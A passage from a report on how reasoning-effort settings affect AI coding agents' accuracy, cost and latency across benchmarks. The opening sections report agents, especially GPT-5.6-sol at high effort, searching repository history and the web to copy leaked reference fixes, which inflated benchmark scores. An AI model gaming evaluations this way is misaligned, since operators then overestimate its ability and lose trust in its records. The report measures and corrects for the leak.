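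GPT-5.6-sol opened the reference fix on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. Sun and colleagues describe one task from the Open Library project. With reasoning off, the agent read the problem and the code, wrote a fix and passed, in 15 calls. At xhigh, it did the same work and then searched the full history. It found the reference fix, replaced its own file with the programmers' version, ran their tests, and confirmed that the two files matched. The xhigh run took 27 calls, cost 5.3 times as much, and earned the same score.

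Some of GPT-5.6-sol's extra calls at xhigh were therefore searches for an existing answer. Calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 in this original environment, and the increase may be smaller where there is no existing answer to find.

To see how the agents did without the shortcut, Sun and colleagues removed the old Git history and blocked the internet, except for approved sites for downloading software components. They took the method from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 article from the coding-tool company Cursor. In this corrected environment, GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the block stopped these attempts.

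Its solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% in the original environment to 59.1% in the corrected one. It lost eight tasks and gained none. At low effort the rate hardly moved:

| GPT-5.6-sol, 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Low | xhigh | Apparent gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 61.4% | 77.3% | 15.9 points |
| Corrected environment | 59.1% | 59.1% | 0 points |

With only 44 tasks and one run each, the zero doesn't prove that effort made no difference. Sun and colleagues also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which most affects expensive high-effort runs. Still, most of xhigh's apparent advantage for this model probably came from the leak.

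Other models kept part of their gain. Kimi K3 improved by 27 points from low to max effort in the original environment and by 16 in the corrected one. At their highest effort, all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower in the corrected environment.

Jain measured the same effect on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Sealing off the history and the internet lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 5.2 points at low effort, 4.0 at medium, 3.8 at high, 8.2 at xhigh and 9.1 at max. The loss was largest at the two highest levels, though it didn't rise steadily with effort. The improvement from low to max shrank by about a third, from 11.7 points to 7.7.

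The size of the effect also depends on the model and the prompt. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the leaked history from SWE-Bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by nearly 7 points but barely changed the scores of several other models. Jain found a drop of less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. In *Dissecting model behavior*, a smaller model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 17 points higher with the leak than without it when told to inspect the Git history.

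### What a leak does to a reliability record

Suppose the refund company had built its record by giving the agent 500 old requests with the clerk's decisions still in the order notes. The agent rarely opens the notes at low effort, but at high effort it often reads them and copies what the clerk decided. Its record at high effort might then show 90% accuracy even if it would get only 80% of new requests right, since new requests come without a decision to copy.

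The company would trust the high-effort agent too much and overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by switching to low effort.

A programmer who found a ready-made fix in a project's history would be right to use it, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. Looking up an earlier solution distorts a record only if the answer is available during the test and missing in real use.

Counting every copied answer in the old runs as a failure would overcorrect, because an agent may copy an answer it could have worked out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so counting all 351 as failures would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. To find out what the agent can do without the answers, the operator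 has to remove them and run the tasks again.

Even the corrected score of 59.1% is a flawed measure of ability. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are defective, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the hidden tests require details that the task description never mentions, so an agent that writes its own sensible solution may fail tests it would pass by copying the reference fix. Part of the drop from 77.3% to 59.1% may therefore come from defective tasks that GPT-5.6-sol could pass only by copying.

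Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, deleted the leaked history and blocked internet access. GPT-5.6-Sol at xhigh effort solved 95.5% of the 642 remaining tasks. They used a different harness from Sun and colleagues and report only one effort level for each model, so their results don't show how much the score depends on effort.

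## How accuracy changes with effort, and which tasks are gained and lost

An agent usually solves more tasks at a higher effort level, but the gain varies widely between models, and a few models show no steady gain. The average success rate doesn't show which tasks the agent solved. After a change of effort, an agent typically fails some tasks it solved before and solves some it failed before. This also happens when the agent repeats the tasks at the same effort level, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the change of effort caused.

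### Success rates by level

The table shows three of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026 on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the range in which the true success rate could plausibly lie given only 89 tasks. The top level is xhigh for the GPT models and max for Inkling.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Top level |
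|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3% (30–50) | 49.4% (39–60) | 52.8% (43–63) | 62.9% (53–72) | 70.8% (61–79) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7% (50–70) | 65.2% (55–74) | 68.5% (58–77) | 74.2% (64–82) | 74.2% (64–82) |
| Inkling | 42.7% (33–53) | 31.5% (23–42) | 29.2% (21–39) | 36.0% (27–46) | 37.1% (28–47) |

GPT-5.6-luna improves at every step, from 44 solved tasks at low effort to 63 at xhigh. GPT-5.6-terra gains eight tasks between low and high, then levels off. Inkling does best with reasoning off, solving 38 tasks, compared with 26 at medium effort and 33 at max. The intervals for Inkling's effort levels overlap, so their true order is uncertain, but there is no sign that accuracy rises steadily with effort.

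Inkling's accuracy does rise with effort on exams. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, it rose from 65.3% at low effort to 87.9% at max. An operator who chose Inkling's effort level from its exam results would expect a gain that didn't appear on the command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench's time limits may partly explain the difference. Sun and colleagues tripled them for Inkling but kept them the same at every effort level, so slow high-effort runs had less time to spare.

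Newer models show larger effects. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, simulated a food delivery company with 81 million orders and gave agents 210 tasks in its databases, such as forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and allocating bonuses. A task earns up to 100 points, with partial credit, and a very bad forecast can score as low as −200. These are the mean scores for six of the models:

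| Model | Low | Medium | High | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | not offered |

All seven OpenAI and Anthropic models with several effort levels improved with each increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max stopped improving after medium, and their small declines at high could be due to chance.

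How much accuracy a model loses when an operator lowers effort by one level depends on the model and the starting level, even for two models from the same company on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 loses 4 points from xhigh to high and 17 points from medium to low. Claude Sonnet 5.5 loses the most from high to medium.

Claude Opus 5.5 also did badly at low effort in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), where it analysed simulated particle collisions to measure the mass of the Higgs boson. A score of 100% means the analysis was as good as an expert's. All three low-effort sessions scored 11% or less. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three medium sessions ranged from 8% to 89%. Low effort was probably too little for this task, but three sessions per level are too few to rank the other levels.

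### Solved sets and turnover

A solved set is the set of tasks that an agent solves at a given effort level. If extra effort only added solutions, the solved set at high effort would include every task solved at low effort. An operator could then raise the effort level without losing any task the agent already solved.

That isn't what Sun and colleagues observed. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol, the total even fell when effort rose from high to xhigh, from 76 solved tasks to 73. Looking only at the totals, an operator would conclude that three tasks had changed. In fact, 13 had:

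| GPT-5.6-sol, 89 Terminal-Bench tasks | Solved at xhigh | Failed at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at high | 68 | 8 |
| Failed at high | 5 | 8 |

The model lost eight tasks and gained five, but a net score shows only the difference, a loss of three. Three losses and no gains would give the same net score, as would 20 losses and 17 gains.

A model can also lose some tasks while its overall score rises. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA Diamond questions at medium effort than at low effort, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. It solved 21 questions that it had missed at low effort, but failed all four attempts on five that it had solved.

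Turnover matters to an operator who has used past runs to decide which work to check. If the refund company stopped reviewing requests about damaged goods because the agent never got them wrong at high effort, the agent could start making mistakes on those unreviewed requests when the effort setting changes.

### How much turnover chance produces

An operator can't attribute the eight lost tasks to effort without knowing how many tasks the agent would have lost on a second run at the same level. Sun and colleagues ran each Terminal-Bench task only once per level, so their main results don't show this number.

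An agent might always solve 65 of 89 tasks, never solve four, and have a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20. If someone runs it twice without changing anything, then on average five of those 20 tasks are solved in both runs, five only in the first, five only in the second, and five in neither. The agent solves about 75 tasks in each run, yet appears to lose five tasks and gain five others.

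The totals also vary between identical runs, which in this example differ by three or more solved tasks about 43% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol's drop from 76 to 73, with eight tasks lost and five gained, looks much like the difference between two runs of this imaginary agent at the same effort.

The general rule is

expected losses = Σ p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of solving each task and the sum runs over all the tasks. The expected number of gains is the same. A task at 50% contributes 0.25 to the sum, a task at 90% contributes 0.09, and a task that the agent always or never solves contributes nothing.

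The rule separates the two refund agents that both average 90%. If the company reruns the 500 requests at high effort, the agent that fails only on gift-card orders will get the same 450 right again. The agent with a 10% chance of failing on any request will also get about 450 right, but about 45 decisions will change from right to wrong and about 45 from wrong to right. Rerunning old requests before changing the effort level would show the company how many decisions to expect to change by chance.

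Real agents can pass different tasks from one run to the next. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate software through its screen, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs with the same settings. But the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks, with equal numbers gained and lost. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, compared two sets of first attempts by a model called M2.7 at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model pick its most likely next token every time. The outcome changed on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%.

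GPT-5.6-sol's results changed on 13 of 89 tasks (14.6%), which is between those two figures. The comparison is rough because turnover depends on how many tasks are near the limit of an agent's ability. Even so, chance alone could explain the 14.6%.

The uncertain tasks can make up a large part of a test. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identically configured runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 coding test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, so an operator who watched only that score would have considered the agent very stable.

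The average becomes unreliable with fewer tasks or larger swings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna gained 3.4 points from low to medium effort, which is within that range, and 21.4 points from low to xhigh, which is far above it.

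Chance has one helpful property, which is that it produces about as many gains as losses. A strong imbalance is therefore evidence of a real effect. *CLASHarness* compared low and high effort on the same 600 rounds of computer tasks:

| Model | Lost at high | Gained at high | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 53 | +42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 33 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 27 | +9 |

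Higher effort clearly helped Claude Sonnet 5. Its 64 changed rounds split 11 to 53, and a split that uneven would almost never occur if effort made no difference. The two Opus models also did better at higher effort, but those results could be chance.

### What the repeated runs show

Sun and colleagues checked their findings on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Its developers had released four runs per task at each effort level for five of the eight models. Here, Sun and colleagues counted a task as lost only if at least one of a model's four runs passed at the lower effort level and all four failed at the higher one.

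Every model still lost some tasks at each step from one effort level to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh, so its total fell from 90 to 85. GPT-5.6-sol lost three and gained two over the same step. GLM-5.2 lost eight and gained 18 between high and max. Only GPT-5.6-luna solved every task at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest, and there were only five such tasks.

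This rule sounds strict, but it only moves the uncertainty to harder tasks. A task that the agent solves half the time now counts as solved in 94% of cases, so it rarely changes sides. But take a task that the agent solves only 16% of the time, at any effort level. The chance that at least one of four runs passes is

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50.

Twenty tasks like that would again produce about five losses and five gains even if the agent hadn't changed. The losses on DeepSWE are therefore weak evidence that higher effort did harm.

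Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the reversals in the repeated runs occur at rates comparable to chance. They describe these as observed reversals and do not claim a systematic decrease. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved", which a reader could easily take to mean that the extra reasoning caused the failures.

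A user who gets only one run may see an agent fail at high effort on a task it solved at low effort, but the agent may also fail that task on a second run at low effort. The published results don't show that more effort lowers the chance of success on any particular task. It may well do so on a few, such as those where an agent keeps working after it has a correct solution and breaks something. Proving that more effort hurts on a given task would take dozens of runs of it at both levels.

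The refund company shouldn't treat a single correct decision at high effort as proof that the agent can handle that request, even at that setting. It also shouldn't blame the low setting for every request that goes wrong after the switch.

Some gains from effort are hard to attribute to luck. In one Argo-Bench task, the agent has to build a table of a marketing campaign's results, which requires working out who was a member when each message went out. Tomitsuka and colleagues tried 47 combinations of model and effort level, and only three produced the right table: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at xhigh. All three models failed at low, medium and high.

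Results on another Argo-Bench task seem to reflect luck. The agent has to find groups of shops and customers who collude on false refunds, and freeze the shops' payouts without harming honest ones. GPT-6 Astra found all ten groups and spared every innocent shop at low and high effort, but not at medium or xhigh, a pattern that no sensible account of effort would explain. Tomitsuka and colleagues point out that one run per setting is weak evidence of a model's reliability on this task.

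### One task, many times

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents repeatedly build the same application, an online board where a team can post, move and discuss notes. Most benchmarks instead run many tasks once or a few times each. A person checked each version of the board against 14 criteria, such as whether it could be installed and whether notes survived a restart.

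The study covers 90 runs, but its main effort comparison uses 36 of them, all with Claude Opus 4.7. At High effort, 5 of 18 runs (28%) met every criterion at the first attempt, compared with 16 of 18 (89%) at xHigh. The High runs needed 16 follow-up prompts to fix faults, and the xHigh runs needed 3.

The average score rose only slightly, from 41.0 out of 42 at High to 41.8 at xHigh, because an agent kept two of the three points for a criterion if it fixed the fault after one prompt. The published scores imply that the agents met about 93% of the individual criteria at the first attempt at High, and about 99% at xHigh. A perfect run must meet all 14 criteria at the first attempt, so a small gain on each criterion produced a large gain in perfect runs.

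The 28% and 89% should still be treated with caution. They pool three conditions: the plain task, the task with a browser testing tool, and the task with a long prompt asking for attractive design. Mehta later tried a one-paragraph version of the design prompt and reported it separately. Only one of six runs was perfect at each level, so the short prompt had removed the benefit of effort in those runs. Including them gives 6 of 24 perfect runs at High and 17 of 24 at xHigh, or 25% and 71%, which is still a large difference.

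The study also used only one task and one grader, and Mehta did not assign the runs to conditions at random. Most of the faults at High involved installing and starting the software. The results are good evidence that xHigh made Claude Opus 4.7 more consistent at this job, but they don't show how that setting would affect an agent whose mistakes come from misreading a rule on final sales.

### When the measure decides the result

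When success can be measured in several ways, more effort may improve one measure and leave another unchanged. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents records of a game in which players trade letters and form words. The agents had to write a program that either predicted each player's next move or simulated whole games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were each tested at three effort levels, and 140 of the 144 planned runs produced valid results.

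He and colleagues told each agent which of four measures to optimise. As effort rose, agents got better at predicting rare moves, such as asking a neighbour for a letter. Their simulated players also chose each new word more like real players, who usually pick one close in spelling to the last. Scores for predicting moves overall and for matching the simulated players' totals to the real ones stayed flat.

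None of these effects remained statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for testing four measures. Each average comes from about a dozen runs per effort level, so they could easily have missed a moderate gain. The setting labeled "low" for Claude Opus 4.7 was actually medium, so the study doesn't show what happens when an operator moves Claude from medium to low.

The pattern is still plausible. Players do nothing most of the time, so a program can score well overall without learning much about rare moves. A refund queue may be similar. If 95 requests in 100 are routine and extra effort helps only with the other five, the agent's overall accuracy will barely change, even if it handles difficult disputes much better. To notice the improvement, the company would have to measure accuracy on the disputes separately.

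### An older result that pointed the other way

In the abstract of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (October 2025) say that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. In the body of the paper, they report the weaker result that more effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Others still cite the finding as evidence against high effort, and Sun and colleagues repeat the stronger wording from the abstract.

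If effort had no effect, roughly half of the combinations would come out lower by chance, and some would tie. Twenty-one out of 36 is close to that, so it gives little reason to think that effort was harmful, though it does suggest that the benefit was small or uneven.

The result also comes from models that their makers have since replaced several times: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. For the three Claude models, Kapoor and colleagues compared reasoning turned off with a "high" setting that allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, an eighth of the largest budget on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared low with high only for o4-mini. An operator choosing a level for Claude Opus 5.5 can learn much more from the Argo-Bench scores.

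### Why the studies disagree

More effort cannot raise a score that is already perfect. Claude Opus 5 had full marks at the default setting in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, so its scores did not change with effort. It first appeared to lose two of 31 points on one task, but the researchers traced both to faults in their own checking program. On the 180 harder tasks of *Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests how agents handle spatial problems, the same model's score rose from 35.0% at low effort to 50.6% at max.

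The effort levels a study tests also matter, because the largest improvement may come anywhere on the scale. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to run experiments and state a range for its answer, and scored the range for being both narrow and correct. On 38 tasks that the benchmark labels "physics-wrong", high effort improved the score 2.9-fold over the default, and xhigh improved it 28-fold. The median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens between those two levels. A study that stopped at high would have missed most of the benefit. On Argo-Bench, the same model made its largest gain between low and medium.

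The effect of effort also differs between models on the same questions. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to work out from images what a physical apparatus is doing. On 200 questions, a Sol model's accuracy rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while a Gemini model's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. These were single questions, not agent runs, but they show that a real decline in average accuracy is possible for some models.

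Small samples also add disagreements between results. *SWE-Test* (2026) had GLM-5.1 look for security flaws in software and found that its success rose steadily with effort when it received feedback. Without feedback, the model succeeded in four of 60 trials at low effort and two of 60 at medium, but still did best at high effort.

The leaked fixes in SWE-Bench Pro inflated some of the measured gains. With the leak, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 54.5% at low effort to 79.5% at xhigh. Without it, the score fell from 56.8% to 50.0%.

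An operator can't settle these disagreements by averaging the studies, because each benchmark has its own mix of easy, uncertain and impossible tasks, and the refund company's queue has a different mix. If the agent gets the same nine requests in ten right at every effort level, the setting can change its accuracy only on the remaining tenth, even if effort makes a large difference on a benchmark.

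## Latency, cost and choosing effort task by task

When the refund agent would get a request right at any effort level, high effort adds cost and delay but no accuracy. To measure that extra cost, Sun and colleagues compared effort levels only on tasks that a model had solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average API charge rose from $0.27 per task at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh.

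### Two ways effort adds to the bill

At higher effort, a model writes more reasoning in each call. It may also make more calls, and each call costs more than the last because the harness sends the whole history again and the provider charges for reading it. If a run starts with s tokens of instructions and each step adds a tokens, then over n calls the model reads

n × s + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

tokens in total. Suppose the refund agent starts with 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. It reads 65,000 tokens over 10 calls and 230,000 over 20, so doubling the calls multiplies the reading by about 3.5. Providers usually charge less for text they have stored from an earlier request, which reduces this cost but doesn't remove it.

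GPT-5.6-sol's costs followed a similar pattern. Its calls per run roughly doubled between low effort and xhigh, and its input charges rose 3.5-fold, from $0.17 to $0.60. Output, including hidden reasoning, made up the other $0.54 of the increase in total cost. Some of the extra calls were searches for the leaked fixes, but in the corrected environment all eight models still cost more at their highest effort level than at their lowest.

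How much the cost rises with effort depends on the task. From low to xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol's cost rose 2.5-fold on Terminal-Bench, 4.5-fold on SWE-Bench Pro and 4.2-fold on DeepSWE. Claude Sonnet 5's rose 3.0-fold on Terminal-Bench and 5.2-fold on DeepSWE. The largest increase between any model's lowest and highest effort levels was 42-fold. On DeepSWE, input made up 69 to 91% of the API charge, so an operator who tracks only reasoning tokens would miss most of the cost.

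Re-reading also explains why turning reasoning off can cost more than low effort. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many calls as at low effort, and its average input charge rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task. This increase was much larger than the saving on reasoning tokens.

Operators can sometimes save money without changing the effort level. Zeng and colleagues had a judging model mark repeated information, duplicate lookups and filler in Kimi K3's runs. Deleting such text while the agent worked removed 41 to 46% of its reasoning, with little loss of performance on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas. But deleting text too early can do harm. In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, they deleted the marked text only after the first turn, a median of 111 tokens. The share of tasks solved fell from 75.3% to 65.6%, with nine tasks lost and none gained.

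### Why list prices mislead

Switching to a model with a lower price per token doesn't always save money. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on nine sets of questions and compared the bills for every pair. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher because it used far more reasoning tokens. Leaving out the charges for reasoning reduced the number of these reversals by 70%. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study found reversals in about one in three of 336 comparisons.

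These rankings also depend on the effort settings. Each model ran at a single setting, with GPT-5.2 at high effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning. In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower list price. That comparison is therefore between a model that was reasoning and one that wasn't.

The cost of a single request is also hard to predict. Chen and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems six times on three models. The longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. An operator who compares two effort levels on a handful of requests may mostly be measuring this variation.

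### The cost of waiting

Higher effort also takes up the time of anyone waiting for the result. Sun and colleagues put a price on that time:

full cost = API charge + w × N / (3,600 × r)

Here w is an hourly wage, set at $33.54, the average US wage across all occupations. N is the number of tokens the model generates, including reasoning, and r is its speed in tokens per second. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

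For GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh, the full cost of a SWE-Bench Pro task was $4.62. The API charge was $1.24, and the other $3.38 (73%) was the cost of about six minutes of a person's waiting time, valued at $33.54 an hour. At $71.20 an hour, the average wage of a US software developer, the same task would cost about $8.40.

The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while the model generates text, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people often do other work while they wait. It also leaves out time spent in queues, reading the prompt and running tools, so it underestimates the cost for a user who has to wait. If the refund agent works through its queue overnight, nobody is waiting, so the API charge is the better measure. The full cost is more relevant if a clerk has a customer on the phone.

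Raising effort can increase working time more sharply than cost. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a personal blog post, uses figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Between high and max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated cost per test task more than doubled, from $0.43 to $0.95, while its total working time roughly tripled, from 88 to 270 hours. Its score rose from 57 to 61.

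### When a late answer counts as a failure

A few answers can take much longer than average. In July 2026, Moon timed Claude Fable 5, at its default high effort, on 20 competition mathematics problems. The median answer took 17.8 seconds and the slowest took 482.9 seconds (about eight minutes). All the answers were correct, so a one-minute limit would have made the model fail at least one problem that it solved.

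A deadline can do more damage than you would expect from the share of late answers. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 decided whether to accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory. The system automatically rejected any sample whose answer came late. The paper scored each answer by how much better it was than automatic rejection.

With low-effort reasoning and a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers arrived on time. Those answers had an average value of 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the late ones. The model produced 96% of the on-time answers without reasoning, so the deadline mostly removed the answers it had reasoned about. An operator who multiplied the average value of all answers (0.16) by the share on time would expect about 0.073 per decision, but the system delivered 0.023. Part of the difference came from mixing easy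 and hard cases, but within groups of similar cases the multiplication still predicted twice the value delivered.

Raising the effort level made the longest waits longer. On another 1,200 decisions, this time without a deadline, Barazandeh and colleagues found that the slowest 1% of responses took at least 8.6 seconds at low effort and 14.2 seconds at high effort. They detected no improvement in the decisions at high effort.

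Waiting times also depend on how busy the server is. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and gave it 45 seconds to answer. The share of its reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% with 8 simultaneous requests to 1.4% with 56. A large provider has far more capacity, but an operator with its own server could see a similar drop at busy times. A record from a quiet month would then be a poor guide to a busy one, even at the same effort level.

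In other settings, a slow agent gets fewer chances to act. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested agents in the video game *League of Legends*, which keeps running while the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra's average response time rose from 7.5 seconds at low effort to 16.7 at high, and its average number of turns fell from 44 to 27. It completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, though chance could explain a difference of three tasks.

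### Time limits and output caps

Many benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed time and count the run as a failure. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, blames such limits for a drop in the score of a coding agent from the software company LangChain. Using GPT-5.2-Codex on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent scored 63.6% at high effort but 53.9% when it ran at xhigh throughout.

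Timeouts are a plausible explanation for the drop, because Trivedy says that more reasoning could more than double the time and tokens used. But he doesn't report how many runs timed out at either level or how the agent scored with more time, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from timeouts and how much from worse work at xhigh. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 9.7-point drop, which is larger than the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs on another benchmark.

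LangChain used xhigh effort for planning and final checks, and high for the work in between. The agent then scored 66.5%. Trivedy notes that different ways of dividing the effort made little difference in trial runs, so the result is weak evidence for this particular split.

Benchmark developers can reduce the problem by setting more generous limits. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with more time and computing power than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the output limit.

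Operators can test the effect of a shorter time limit without rerunning the agent. *AlphaDiana* (2026) took the recorded times of past runs, applied 17 shorter limits, and counted a correct answer as a failure if it came after the limit. The refund company could do the same with its 500 high-effort decisions if it had logged how long each one took.

An output cap can end a run even sooner. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks with a cap of 1,024 tokens per request. With 128 tools available instead of 8, average success fell by 12.3 points across 21 configurations. In the six configurations that hit the cap most often, it fell by 43.7 points. Raising the cap sixteenfold cut that loss to 2.7 points.

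Xu and colleagues note that a model may reach the cap before it has called any tool, and the grader will then record that it failed to choose the right one. An operator who reads that label would try to improve the agent's choice of tools when it only needed a higher cap. The study didn't vary effort, but the longer reasoning at higher effort makes this mislabeling more likely.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the truncation rate, the share of responses cut off by the cap, as the main way to detect the problem. If a score is unexpectedly low and this rate is high, the score partly reflects the cap, and the remedy is to raise the cap and measure again. A generous cap may eliminate the problem. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna never reached a cap of 128,000 tokens in 500 single-call runs each. Qwen3.8-27B did reach it, and raising its cap to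 250,000 tokens improved its score by 3.2 points, to 70.0%.

### Starting low and escalating

An operator can start each task at low effort and raise it only if the first attempt fails. In the version Sun and colleagues tested, the agent makes one attempt at its lowest reasoning level. If an external check rejects the result, the agent starts from scratch at the highest level.

Let c(low) and c(high) be the average costs of an attempt, and p the share of tasks that pass at low effort. If failed tasks cost about as much as the others, the average cost is

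c(low) + (1 − p) × c(high)

This is less than c(high) when p is greater than c(low) / c(high). With GPT-5.6-sol's charges of $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at high effort, escalation saves money if low effort solves more than about 22% of the tasks, not counting the cost of the check.

Sun and colleagues calculated the results from runs they had already recorded. Compared with always using the highest level, escalation reduced the median model's API cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Four of the eight models cost more with escalation on that benchmark, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose cost rose by 88.3%.

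Escalation matched or beat the highest level for every model on every benchmark, but the calculation guarantees this because it counts every task the agent solved at the highest level, plus any it solved only at the lowest. Escalation also gives the agent a second attempt, which a single high-effort run does not.

Sun and colleagues compared three ways of retrying on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE to separate the benefit of higher effort from the benefit of a second attempt. The agent got a second attempt only if the first failed. "High" in this table means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, whose two levels are high and max.

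| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks for every model, so escalation is useful for saving money rather than for getting the best results. For GPT-5.6-sol, escalation cost 37% less than two high-effort attempts, and its solve rate was 3.1 points lower. For GPT-5.6-luna, which solves almost none of these tasks at low effort, the solve rate was 13.5 points lower.

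### The check decides whether escalation works

The refund company relies on its clerk to judge whether a decision is right, because it has no equivalent of the tests that show whether a benchmark attempt succeeded. If the clerk has to check every low-effort decision, the company loses the saving it wanted from unsupervised work.

A cheaper check that misses errors can make escalation less accurate than using high effort throughout. Suppose low effort gets 850 of 1,000 refunds right, high effort gets 900 right, and a high-effort retry corrects half of the errors it receives. With a perfect check, the company retries all 150 errors and gets 925 decisions right. If the check catches only 60 errors, the company gets 880 right, fewer than the 900 it would get by using high effort from the start. A check that also rejects correct decisions adds the cost of unnecessary retries, which may replace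 some of those decisions with wrong ones.

A second AI model may not be good enough to check an agent's work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that models reviewing finished software did barely better than chance. However, when agents were told only that their work had failed a reliable outside check, they repaired between a third and a half of their failures in one round. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 had repaired 54 to 59% after eight rounds, with little improvement after the fourth. The study recommends telling the agent what is wrong instead of adding more rounds.

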